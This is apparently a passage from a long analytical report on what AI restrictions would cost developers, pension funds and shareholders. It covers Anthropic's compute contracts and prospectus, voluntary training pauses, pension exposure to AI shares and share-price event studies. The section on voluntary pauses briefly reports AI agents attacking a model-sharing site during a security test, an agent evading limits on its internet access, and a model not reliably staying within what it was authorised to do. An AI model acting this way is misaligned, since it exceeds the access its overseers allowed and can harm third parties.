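In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 55 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. If it could stop those payments during a month's suspension of sales, it would be about $2.4 billion worse off.

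A suspended developer mostly couldn't cut its computing costs. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It will also pay SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is running, which it expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A suspended developer with contracts like these would lose close to the full $5.3 billion.

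The developer could lose more after the suspension ended. Business Today reports that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract. If customers who provided 10 per cent of revenue stayed away for the remaining 335 days of the year, the developer would lose another $6 billion in revenue, for a total of about $11.3 billion. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and it would be too high if the government suspended competing models at the same time, because customers would have fewer alternatives.

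The damage would be smaller if the government still allowed training, because the developer could use the idle chips to train its next model and would not waste all the compute it had paid for. Anthropic could also survive a month without revenue, because it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and then raised more than $107 billion from its listing and a private sale of shares. A longer stop would be more dangerous. Anthropic said in its prospectus that even slower growth than expected could leave it short of cash and in default on financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

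### A year without training

A halt to training would leave those sales in place, but it could reduce Anthropic's value by far more than a month's revenue. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, while it was making an operating loss.

Suppose a halt delayed all the profits investors expect from the company by exactly one year, and investors required a return of 10 per cent a year. The present value of those profits would be divided by 1.1, so the company's value would fall from $1.5 trillion to about $1.36 trillion. The loss of about $136 billion is roughly 25 times the revenue forgone in the 30-day suspension.

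The real loss could be larger or smaller. If investors doubted that the halt would end after a year, they would cut their estimates further. But a developer that stops training can use its chips to serve customers, and if the halt applies to every rival, its current models stay competitive for longer, so its profits during the halt might even rise. Investors' estimates can also change without any restriction. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers put Anthropic's fair value at up to $2 trillion early in October, then lowered it to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances.

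Shareholders bear this kind of loss first. It affects the company when the company needs to raise money. Anthropic has just raised money. OpenAI expects to use up $85 billion of cash in 2028 and to have no positive cash flow until 2030, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by IBTimes UK. A halt that frightened investors would therefore threaten OpenAI's plans sooner than Anthropic's, even if both companies kept all their customers.

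### What Anthropic tells investors about regulation

Anthropic devotes 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risk factors, the section in which a company lists what could hurt its shareholders. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. Leaving one out can expose them to lawsuits. A listed risk therefore shows that the company and its lawyers thought an event was possible, but it is weak evidence that they expect it.

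Some passages closely match restrictions on the ladder. Anthropic writes that its models may improve faster than its safety measures, which could make "regulatory intervention" more likely. It may discover a dangerous ability only after releasing a model, and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic also expects increasingly organised opposition to data centres to make compute harder to obtain. If the company lost a large site, its other sites might not be able to take over that site's work.

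Anthropic also mentions political retaliation, including investigations and selective enforcement, and it has already been in conflict with the government. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for all lawful purposes. The Department of War then designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

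The Commerce Department had separately restricted exports of two Anthropic models, then lifted those limits in late June. Despite the lost business, Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second. Nobody outside the company can tell how much faster it would have grown without the restrictions.

A general halt to training would conflict with Anthropic's central plan. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the company intends to have its AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, and believes it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also finds that Anthropic will, on its own initiative, let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

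### When developers slowed themselves

Both companies voluntarily stopped some work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, during a security test. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September OpenAI paused further training and testing of its most capable models after an agent evaded limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what OpenAI had authorised it to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,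 WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks.

None of these decisions is known to have taken a product away from paying customers, so the companies probably lost little or no existing revenue. They did lose time, and OpenAI also lost or postponed whatever GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned. Neither company appears to have published an estimate of these losses. When OpenAI spoke to investors in October, it still projected that annualised revenue would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year, although a company seeking money has an incentive to make optimistic projections.

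Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from about 145 per cent in the quarter before, but the pause probably explains little of the slowdown. thezvi blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker than its competitors'. If he is right, falling behind costs a company revenue, which helps to explain why it might accept a short pause in some of its work but refuse a long one that its rivals did not share.

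Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to such a pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, once included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A voluntary pause is therefore least likely when the race is close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for the whole industry to slow the release of new capabilities, but the company launched another model, Opus 5.5, soon after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

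A public restriction could solve part of this problem for the companies, because if all of them had to stop, none would lose customers to another. Some developers might therefore prefer a compulsory halt to a voluntary one, even though the compulsory halt would stop more work in total. But they would have to believe the government could enforce it against everyone, including foreign competitors.

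### Why companies want different rules

Developers disagree partly because they differ in size. The $20 million test imagined in the theory section would cost Anthropic about 0.03 per cent of its annualised revenue, but it would cost a start-up with sales of $50 million 40 per cent of its revenue. A large developer could support such a test because it thinks the test is needed, because the test would burden smaller rivals, or both, and its accounts would not show which.

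National rules can also save a large developer money. If fifty states each required their own $20 million test, one model would cost $1 billion to approve. A single federal test would cut this to $20 million if the federal law preempted, or displaced, the state laws. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company that calls for such rules may be asking for more federal regulation and less state regulation.

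Anthropic has a further interest in safety rules because it markets itself as the careful developer. It warns that safety failures could damage its brand, and a rule that made competitors take similar precautions would reduce the disadvantage of taking them. Its legal structure gives its managers some freedom to support such a rule. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and a company formed by its founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the seven founders also own about 10 per cent of the shares, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so they would lose heavily if a restriction reduced the company's value.

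The companies that supply compute have different interests again. If a government suspended Claude, Amazon and Google would still be entitled to their payments for as long as Anthropic could make them, and their own AI models might attract some of its customers. A moratorium on new data centres would make Amazon's and Google's existing ones more valuable but would threaten Nvidia's sales. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia do share an interest in Anthropic's value, because all three bought shares in the private sale that accompanied its listing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Each would therefore bear part of the loss from a restriction aimed at Anthropic alone.

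## Holdings data: pension funds' and households' stake in AI shares

When a restriction lowers the value of an AI company, its shareholders lose first, and public employees' pension funds are among the larger shareholders. American state and local funds have between $578.1 billion and $706.6 billion in AI-related companies, according to the Equable Institute's *State and Local Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion Invested* (2026). *'There is no escaping'* (John, 2026) reports that this is 9 to 11 per cent of the $6.42 trillion they held on 30 June 2026.

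### How Equable reaches its estimate

The Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026*, published in July, gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers drew up a basket of AI-related companies: the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla), 14 software companies such as Palantir, 14 infrastructure and power companies such as Dell, and 15 makers of chips and AI equipment such as TSMC. They then looked for these companies in the Form 13F filings of the 25 largest public funds, which hold about two-thirds of all public pension assets. Form 13F filings are the quarterly lists of US-traded shares that large investors must give the Securities and Exchange Commission.

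The November estimate applies the same approach to holdings at the end of June. Ehsan (2026), in *State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion Riding on Tumbling AI*, breaks down the upper figure. About $396 billion is shares that 24 of the 25 funds reported directly. The rest is estimated, with $180 billion for listed shares that funds do not itemise and $130 billion for private equity and corporate debt. The first two amounts add up to about the lower figure, so nearly all of the difference between the two estimates is private equity and corporate debt.

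Pension funds' private holdings are the least certain part of the data, because in July none of the 25 largest funds had reported its private stakes in particular AI companies. Public pension systems held about $838 billion of private equity of all kinds at the end of 2025, according to FRED's *State and Local Government*, a series based on Census Bureau data. Some of it was in AI developers. Several public plans already had a stake in Anthropic, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is coming to your 401(k)* (2026).

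A rough check suggests the listed shares may also be worth more than Equable estimates. Ehsan reports that the basket made up 35.1 per cent of the listed shares funds disclosed. InvestmentNews' *Public pensions still $1.13T short despite best funded status since 2009* reports that funds have about 44 per cent of their assets in equities. Multiplying the two percentages puts the basket at about 15 per cent of assets, compared with Equable's 9 to 11 per cent. The true figure is probably lower than 15, because Form 13F covers shares traded in the United States, where AI companies have a larger weight than in most foreign markets.

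Equable's basket includes companies that an AI restriction might barely hurt. Apple is the second-largest holding, at $42.5 billion to Nvidia's $47.3 billion, and it earns most of its money from phones and other devices. When AI shares fell on 5 November, Nvidia lost about 9 per cent and Apple less than 2 per cent. Equable's total is therefore a better measure of the amount invested in companies connected with AI than of the amount a restriction would put at risk.

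### Exposure that nobody chose

Most of this money came through index funds, and little of it reflects a decision to invest in AI. Suppose an index consists of 100 companies worth $10 billion each, so that a fund tracking it has 1 per cent of its money in each. If one company rises to $50 billion while the others stay the same, it will make up 4.8 per cent of the fund, although the fund has not bought any more of its shares.

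A group of 52 AI companies made up 20.7 per cent of large pension funds' listed shares at the beginning of 2010 and 38.5 per cent in June 2026, according to Equable figures in CNA's *AI selloff has investors scrambling to measure their true exposure*. Randazzo's *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions* describes how staff at the Los Angeles County employees' fund realised this year that their $94 billion portfolio had unintentionally become concentrated in AI. They put the exposure at 8 to 19 per cent, depending on what they counted.

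New listings will increase pension funds' and households' stake in AI. SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, is not yet in the S&P 500 because its shares have not traded for 12 months, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*. If the same rule applies to Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, S&P 500 index funds will start buying its shares in late 2027 at the earliest, regardless of what their members think of the company.

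A fund can choose to reduce its exposure, as CalPERS, the California public employees' fund and the largest in the country, has partly done. It cut its Nvidia holding by 40 per cent in six months, from about 76.4 million shares at the end of 2025 to 46.1 million at the end of June 2026. The holding was 68.3 million shares at the end of March, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Corporation $NVDA is California Public Employees Retirement System's 2nd Largest Position*. Anton Orlich, the fund's deputy chief investment officer, said that share prices were high and too much money was concentrated in a few companies, according to etnet's *美國退休金巨企減少對大型科技公司投資，降投資風險* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

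But some of the money stayed in AI. In the first quarter CalPERS bought shares in Lam Research, Micron, KLA and Intel, which make chips or chipmaking machines, according to Universal Asset Owners' *CalPERS' AI Exposure Shift Raises a Larger Question for Long-Duration Allocators* (2026). All four are among the 15 largest AI holdings on Equable's list. At the end of June, CalPERS still had $65.2 billion in AI companies, or 10.4 per cent of its assets.

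Britain's largest workplace pension scheme, Nest, had about 11 per cent of its £68.4 billion in the shares and bonds of eleven chip makers and data-centre operators in June, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu. Another British scheme, People's Pension, deliberately gives American companies less weight than the MSCI ACWI, a worldwide share index. They make up about 49 per cent of its main global share portfolio, compared with roughly 64 per cent of the index, according to Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*.

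This caution has reduced returns, because the largest technology companies rose faster than the rest of the market. Canada's CPP Investments is also "knowingly underweight" in American AI shares, and its head accepted lower returns as a result, according to JBizNews' *Canada Pension Boss Warns On AI-Fueled Valuations As Stocks Keep Rising*. Several British fund managers have complained to the financial regulator that pension schemes dropped them for owning too little American technology, Portfolio.hu reports. A manager who follows the index does not risk being dropped in this way, because if the shares fall, every competitor will lose money at the same time.

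### What a 30 per cent fall would cost

If a restriction made every share in Equable's basket fall by 30 per cent and left all other investments unchanged, state and local funds would lose between $173 billion and $212 billion, or about 3 per cent of their assets. A 30 per cent fall is a severe assumption, since Anthropic's value fell by only about 9 per cent in the earlier example of a one-year halt to training. A fall of that size across the basket would cost the funds 1 per cent of their assets or less.

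A 3 per cent loss would widen the national funding gap, the difference between what pension funds have and what they expect to owe, by 15 to 19 per cent. The gap is about $1.13 trillion. Funds would then hold between 82 and 83 per cent of what they need, down from 85 per cent. That is still above the 81.2 per cent they held at the end of 2025, so even a 30 per cent fall in AI shares would undo less than one year's improvement.

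Some funds would lose much more than the average. The table applies the same 30 per cent fall to six of the ten most exposed large funds, using Equable's holdings figures as Chief Investment Officer reports them.

| Fund | AI holdings | Share of fund's assets | Loss from a 30% fall | Loss as share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado public employees | $14.3 billion | 18.7% | $4.3 billion | 5.6% |
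| Minnesota State Board of Investment | $18.6 billion | 17.4% | $5.6 billion | 5.2% |
| New York City funds | $42.5 billion | 14.8% | $12.8 billion | 4.4% |
| New York State teachers | $23.8 billion | 14.6% | $7.1 billion | 4.4% |
| New York State common fund | $34.1 billion | 11.5% | $10.2 billion | 3.5% |
| CalPERS | $65.2 billion | 10.4% | $19.6 billion | 3.1% |

In a defined-benefit plan, the loss reaches the public through employers' contributions. State and local employers now put $31.83 into pensions for every $100 of pay, of which $22.42 goes towards past shortfalls, according to the summary of the Equable Institute's July report. If payments for past shortfalls rose in line with the funding gap, employers would pay another $3.40 to $4.20 per $100 of pay. A school district with a payroll of $100 million would have to find about $4 million a year, or around 50 salaries of $75,000,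 unless taxpayers or the state gave it more money.

Pension funds usually spread an investment loss over several years, so contributions would rise gradually. This delay matters politically because, by the time the school district cuts its budget, the legislators who voted for the restriction may have left office, and the district will probably have other reasons for being short of money. Further contributions would be hardest to afford in Illinois, New Jersey and four other states, where funds are less than 80 per cent funded and pension debt exceeds a tenth of the state's economy.

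Retired public employees would keep their basic pensions but could lose cost-of-living increases. Randazzo told John that a fund with higher costs may be unable to pay them, and that employers may reduce the benefits that workers earn in future. If a retired teacher's pension stays at $3,000 a month while prices rise by 3 per cent a year, it loses about 14 per cent of its buying power in five years.

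A saver with a defined-contribution pension would lose more, and sooner. Large AI companies make up more than a third of the S&P 500, according to Lider. A worker with $100,000 in a fund that tracks this index would lose at least $10,000, or 10 per cent, if those companies' shares fell by 30 per cent. That is more than three times the proportional loss of the average public pension fund, which also owns bonds, property and other assets. A young worker who keeps paying in would at least buy new shares at a lower price.

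### Broad ownership, shallow stakes

In 2022, about 58 per cent of American families owned shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. Only about 21 per cent owned shares directly. Overall ownership rose with income, from roughly a third of families in the lower half of the income distribution to 95 per cent in the top tenth.

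Most shareholders held modest amounts. The median family with shares had about $52,000 in them. If a third of that was in AI companies, a 30 per cent fall in those companies' shares would cost the family around $5,000. Share prices have risen a lot since 2022, so both the loss and the family's wealth would be larger now.

According to the Fed's Distributional Financial Accounts, which track how wealth is distributed across US households, the wealthiest 10 per cent of households own close to 90 per cent of all shares and mutual funds held outside workplace pensions, while the poorer half own about 1 per cent.

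Most families therefore own some shares, but usually not many. A politician could be right to say that a restriction would hurt most families' savings, even though a small minority would bear nearly all the losses. By Olson's reasoning, that minority has the motive and the means to organise, while a family facing a $5,000 loss has little reason to do more than complain.

The Fed survey also misses some people with an interest in AI shares. It does not count a teacher as a shareholder if her only stake in companies such as Nvidia is through a defined-benefit pension fund. In one sense that is right, since her employer bears the first loss. Randazzo says many of the trustees who run these funds do not know their full AI exposure, so their members are unlikely to know it either.

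### What funds do with their stake

Funds have mostly responded to their AI exposure as investors, by measuring it, selling some shares or explaining it to members. No public pension fund appears to have lobbied against an AI restriction to protect its shares. Ohio's public employees' fund (OPERS), which has 10.7 per cent of its assets in AI companies, told members in *Public pensions rebound* that such investments carry "certain risks" but had helped recent returns. The article summarised Equable's findings and gave members no reason to contact a legislator.

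Unions, which might be expected to defend their members' pensions, have influence over some of the funds. Major unions can sway the board of CalPERS, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CalPERS shifts strategy away from stocks in $34-billion bet* (2024), but they used that influence to criticise how companies owned by private equity firms treated their workers. Unions have taken a similar approach to AI. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asked Apple's shareholders to demand a report on the company's use of AI, but the resolution failed with about 37 per cent of the vote. A year later the California Labor Federation sponsored a state bill to require human review when employers used automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it.

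These unions were asking for rules on AI, even though their members' pension funds own AI shares. This makes sense for the members, because a clerk who expects software to replace her could lose her salary, whereas a fall in Nvidia's shares might cost her a small part of a future pension increase.

State governments have a more direct interest than either group, because they cover much of any shortfall in a defined-benefit fund. This could discourage them from restricting AI even without company lobbying. But New York suspended permits for large data centres in July 2026, when its three biggest public funds had about $100 billion invested in AI companies. Minneapolis adopted its moratorium even though Minnesota's state investment board has one of the highest exposures to AI companies in the country. Neither case shows how a government would treat a national halt, because one state's moratorium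 probably has little effect on Nvidia's share price, and funds in the other 49 states would share any loss.

In October 2026 the UK Pensions Regulator sent guidance on AI to all British pension schemes, Portfolio.hu reports. It asked trustees to identify their direct, indirect and hidden exposure to AI, and to test how a shock would affect their portfolios. The regulator was particularly worried about schemes with fewer than 100 members, because only a quarter of them have a formal framework for managing risk, compared with about 90 per cent of large schemes.

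Exposure to AI can be hard to find. Even a municipal bond can depend on AI if the town expects to repay it with taxes from a data centre. PGIM, an American investment manager, now checks every bond and loan in a portfolio of nearly $1 trillion for the effects of AI, including a slowdown in AI spending, according to CNA. Trustees could check their own portfolios in a similar way for the effects of a moratorium or a halt to training. If they did, more funds would know what a restriction might cost them, and some might start to oppose one.

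### The universal-owner argument

Some funds might have a financial reason to support restrictions. A large pension fund, which investors call a universal owner, owns a small part of almost every listed company and expects to own it for decades. If one company profits by harming other companies, the fund gains on that holding and loses on the rest, so it should care more about the whole economy than about any single company.

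Pension funds already use this argument about climate change. Pension Policy International's *US. State And Local Pensions Must Confront AI’s Systemic Risks* quotes Minnesota's investment board as saying that "market returns depend on the long-term health of the economy", and calls on public funds to confront the wider risks of AI as well.

A fund with 10 per cent of its assets in AI companies loses 3 per cent of its total value if a restriction cuts their share prices by 30 per cent. It breaks even if the restriction also makes everything else it owns worth 3.3 per cent more. The restriction could also offset the loss by preventing a disaster. If unrestricted AI had an 8 per cent chance of destroying 40 per cent of the fund's value, removing that risk would be worth about 3.2 per cent of the fund, slightly more than the 3 per cent lost on AI shares.

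The fund's members and sponsors may gain in other ways too. Randazzo, in *The Same Bet, A Thousand Times*, describes how a state could collect less income tax if well-paid employees lose their jobs to AI, and then struggle to pay its pension contributions. A restriction that slowed such job losses could help the government keep up its payments even while the fund's shares fell. Randazzo also points out that if AI improves medicine and people live longer, funds will have to pay pensions for more years, although few people would want a restriction for that reason.

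One objection is that the rest of the portfolio may depend on AI too. Banks, retailers and manufacturers may be worth more today because investors expect AI to cut their costs. If so, a restriction would lower their share prices as well, and the fund would lose more than 3 per cent. But companies that AI threatens to replace, such as some legal and media businesses, would gain. Nobody can say with confidence which effect is larger. The 8 per cent chance of disaster in the example is also invented, and trustees would have no reliable way to estimate the real figure.

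Olson's collective action problem applies to pension funds too. CalPERS owned about 0.28 per cent of Nvidia in the spring, according to MarketBeat. If a restriction protected the whole economy, even the largest fund would receive only a tiny part of the benefit, and it could leave the campaigning to others. Trustees who supported a restriction would also have to explain a loss on AI shares, and the accounts would not show the disaster they had helped to prevent.

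Members of the same fund may also want different things. Someone who will retire in two years has good reason to prefer high share prices now, while a 25-year-old has more to gain from a stable economy in 2060. Trustees generally have a legal duty to look after the financial interests of both. They can defend selling some Nvidia shares as ordinary caution, but would find it harder to justify using the fund's influence to support a law that lowers the value of the shares it keeps.

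## Market reactions: how share prices respond to restrictions, and governments to share prices

The pension losses calculated above assume that AI shares fall by 30 per cent. No AI restriction is known to have caused a fall of that size, but share prices did react when Italy suspended ChatGPT in spring 2023, and again when American voters elected several governors on 3 November 2026 who had promised to pause the building of data centres. The second reaction was large enough for politicians to notice, so it also gives some evidence of whether they back down when markets fall.

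### How an event study works

A share price moves every day for many reasons. An event study therefore estimates what the price would have done without the news, usually from how closely the share followed the market in earlier months, and subtracts that from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market

Suppose a data-centre company's shares normally move by 1.5 per cent when the market moves by 1 per cent. On a day when the market falls by 4 per cent, the shares should fall by 6 per cent. If they fall by 13 per cent instead, the abnormal return is −7 per cent. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, then compare the total with the share's usual swings to judge whether it could be due to chance.

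The method assumes that the news surprised investors. If a restriction would make a share worth 10 per cent less and investors already think it 60 per cent likely, the price falls by about 6 per cent before the announcement, and the announcement lowers it by only about another 4 per cent. The method also assumes that no other important news arrived at the same time. Measuring over a single day makes such an overlap less likely, but it misses investors who react slowly.

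The effect of AI restrictions on share prices is also hard to measure because large AI companies make up so much of the American market. If their shares all fall, the market falls too, so subtracting the market's return from theirs removes part of the effect.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, had a similar problem because the suspension of ChatGPT affected the whole Italian economy. They compared companies that could use ChatGPT a lot with companies that could use it less, rather than subtracting the Italian market's return. OpenAI had no listed shares, so the results concern the shareholders of its actual and potential customers.

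The researchers classed companies as exposed if they were in the information industry or in professional, scientific and technical services, where ChatGPT could do or speed up many tasks. Over the three days after the announcement, exposed Italian shares returned 1.5 percentage points less than other Italian shares. By the end of the suspension, the gap had grown to about 5.5 points.

To check whether exposed companies were doing badly for some other reason, the researchers matched 228 Italian companies with 228 from the rest of the European Union and the United Kingdom, by industry, size and profitability. In the matched group, exposed companies did 4.7 points better than the others during those weeks, while in Italy they did about 4 points worse. The study's main estimate, a loss of 8.7 per cent, is the difference between the two. More than half of it is therefore a gain that exposed Italian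 companies appear to have missed, and that part counts as a loss only if they would have shared in the gain without the suspension.

Two checks support the estimate. When the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022, exposed companies did no worse than others, so they don't seem to suffer more from bad news about Italy in general. The result was also similar when the researchers used only British companies for comparison, which avoids France, Spain and Germany, where investigations announced during the same weeks could also have depressed shares. Still, four weeks is a long time for an event study, and the checks can't rule out that other news affected the result.

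The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction, possibly because the suspension helped some companies and hurt others. Small companies did about 7 points worse than large ones, which fits the idea that a cheap tool had been helping them compete. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024) says the study found a market-wide fall of 1.3 to 1.8 per cent in the first days, but the October 2023 draft does not find one.

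The peer-reviewed version is *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Its summary covers financial analysts and trading conditions but does not mention the loss in exposed companies' value, so that estimate is best treated as a working-paper result. Even if it is right, Italian ministers watching the national index would have seen no reason to worry.

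### The midterms, day by day

American AI shares were already falling before the elections. The Nasdaq, an exchange with many technology companies, had lost about 8 per cent in a month, according to The Standard's *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates the power of data center opponents*. Doan and colleagues report that as the results came in overnight, contracts on the Nasdaq 100 index fell by up to 2.2 per cent, and shares in the South Korean chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell by up to 4 per cent.

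On Wednesday 4 November, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had its best post-midterm day in 44 years, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. Oil fell by more than 8 per cent, and investors seemed to hope that divided government would bring steadier policy. Amazon and Microsoft each rose by about 6 per cent. Kollmann, in *From Micron to AMD, AI Stocks Crater*, explains that some investors expected a slower build-out to reduce these companies' spending and make their existing data centres more valuable.

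The gains disappeared on Thursday. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all shares on the exchange, was down 5.4 per cent in afternoon trading (Almazora, 2026, *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections*). Shares in the chip makers AMD and Micron each fell roughly 15 per cent, and those in CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren, which rent out AI computing capacity, fell between 13 and 17 per cent. Gioino puts the total loss on American shares at roughly $3 trillion.

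The table combines figures from these four accounts. Many of them date from trading hours, so the closing figures may differ.

| Share or index | Wednesday 4 November | Thursday 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +3% | −3% |
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4% |
| Amazon | +6% | −2% to −4% |
| Alphabet | +4.6% | −1% to −3% |
| Nvidia | −3% | −9% |
| Iren | −12.5% | −13% to −17% |

Iren's fall on Wednesday is better evidence about restrictions than its fall on Thursday. Nearly everything fell on Thursday, and volatile shares usually fall furthest when the market drops. But the S&P 500 rose on Wednesday. If Iren normally moved 1.5 times as much as the market, it should have gained 2.4 per cent, so its abnormal return was about −15 per cent. Companies that depended on new data centres fell that day, while companies that already owned many rose. Expected limits on construction explain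 this pattern well, and general worries about the economy do not.

Shares soon recovered part of the loss. They rebounded on Friday morning, and the main index of chip makers gained 6.9 per cent on Monday, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Stock Sell-Off Was A ‘Positioning Reset’*. Even after the fall, that index was up 48 per cent for the year.

### How much building was at risk

Banks quickly estimated how much data-centre capacity was at stake. Goldman Sachs thought temporary halts could affect some 45 per cent of the planned American expansion but expected them to be short-lived, The Standard reports. UBS estimated that about 30 per cent of the capacity due in 2028 was at risk, according to CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counts nine states whose governor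 or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause.

These percentages cover projects in places where a pause is possible, but many of those projects will have permits before a pause begins and go ahead on time, and others would never have been built anyway. *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the research company Rystad Energy, forecasts 121 gigawatts of new capacity between 2027 and 2030. The company expects a new permit pause in Texas lasting until September 2027 to delay about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5 per cent of the total. If the pauses continued for another year, they would delay more than 10 gigawatts, but most of that capacity would be running by the end of 2030 anyway. Rystad Energy thinks stricter terms for connecting to the grid could have a more lasting effect.

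A delay of that size can hardly justify the fall in share prices. In the earlier example of a halt to training, delaying all of a company's profits by a year took about 9 per cent off its value. Nvidia's shares fell by about 9 per cent on 5 November, although the expected pauses would delay only a small part of its customers' building. Either investors overreacted or they feared something worse than state pauses, such as national limits or a general loss of confidence in the AI boom. Investors on 5 November also had less information, because Rystad Energy published its estimate later, after Texas had lifted its existing permit pause.

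### Other reasons to sell

Fear of higher interest rates is one alternative explanation for the selling. Two officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, hinted on Thursday at further increases. Higher rates should hurt AI shares more than most, because so much of their value depends on distant profits. But Almazora reports that the yield on ten-year government bonds fell to its lowest since 9 September. If fear of higher rates had driven the selling, that yield would probably have risen. The fall fits better with investors wanting safety or expecting slower growth.

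Investors also doubted that AI spending would pay off. Kollmann reports that the Nasdaq 100 was heading for a loss of more than $2 trillion in October, as results from large technology companies intensified those doubts. The doubts explain why the market was fragile, but not why it fell on that Thursday, so they and the election result may have worked together. Nigel Green of the investment adviser deVere told clients that technology had become such a crowded trade that "very little" could start a rush to sell, according to CBS News. If he is right, the same election result would have caused a much smaller fall in a calmer year.

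The one-day delay is harder to explain, because investors knew most of the results before trading began on Wednesday. CBS News' business analyst, Jill Schlesinger, thinks they needed time to digest the ballot measures on data centres. By Thursday, investors had also learned that South Korea's main index had fallen by more than 5 per cent overnight and that the chip maker Qualcomm had reported disappointing sales. The delay weakens the case that the election caused Thursday's fall in chip shares, but it matters less for companies like Iren, whose shares had already fallen.

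American shares rose on Wednesday, but the S&P 500 lost about 2.5 per cent over Wednesday and Thursday combined, so an event study of the election would give opposite results depending on whether it included Thursday. Neither result would isolate the effect of AI policy, because the election also changed control of Congress. Tesla and SpaceX fell sharply on Thursday, and KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) reports fears that the new Congress would investigate companies run by Elon Musk, who had spent heavily on Republican candidates.

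Investors had some warning too. Two days before the vote, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) wrote in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that a long permit freeze in Texas was the largest risk to American construction. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, had already suspended approvals. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to go further, but few expected her to win. Her victory therefore changed how long investors expected the pause to last, and share prices probably already reflected some of its cost.

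### A separate fall at Nvidia

Nvidia's shares fell about 7 per cent on 16 April 2025, the day after the company disclosed that the American government would require a licence to export its H20 chips to China. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result. The shares rose about 4 per cent on 15 July, after the company said the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

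The share prices of Nvidia's rivals suggest that its two falls had different causes. On 5 November, Nvidia and Broadcom both fell by about 9 per cent, which is consistent with investors worrying about the whole industry. On 12 November, Nvidia fell by more than 14 per cent before recovering to a loss of 4.6 per cent, while AMD and Broadcom each rose by about 6 per cent, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. Investors were moving money from Nvidia to its competitors that day, so a restriction on AI is unlikely to have caused the fall.

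### Who changed course

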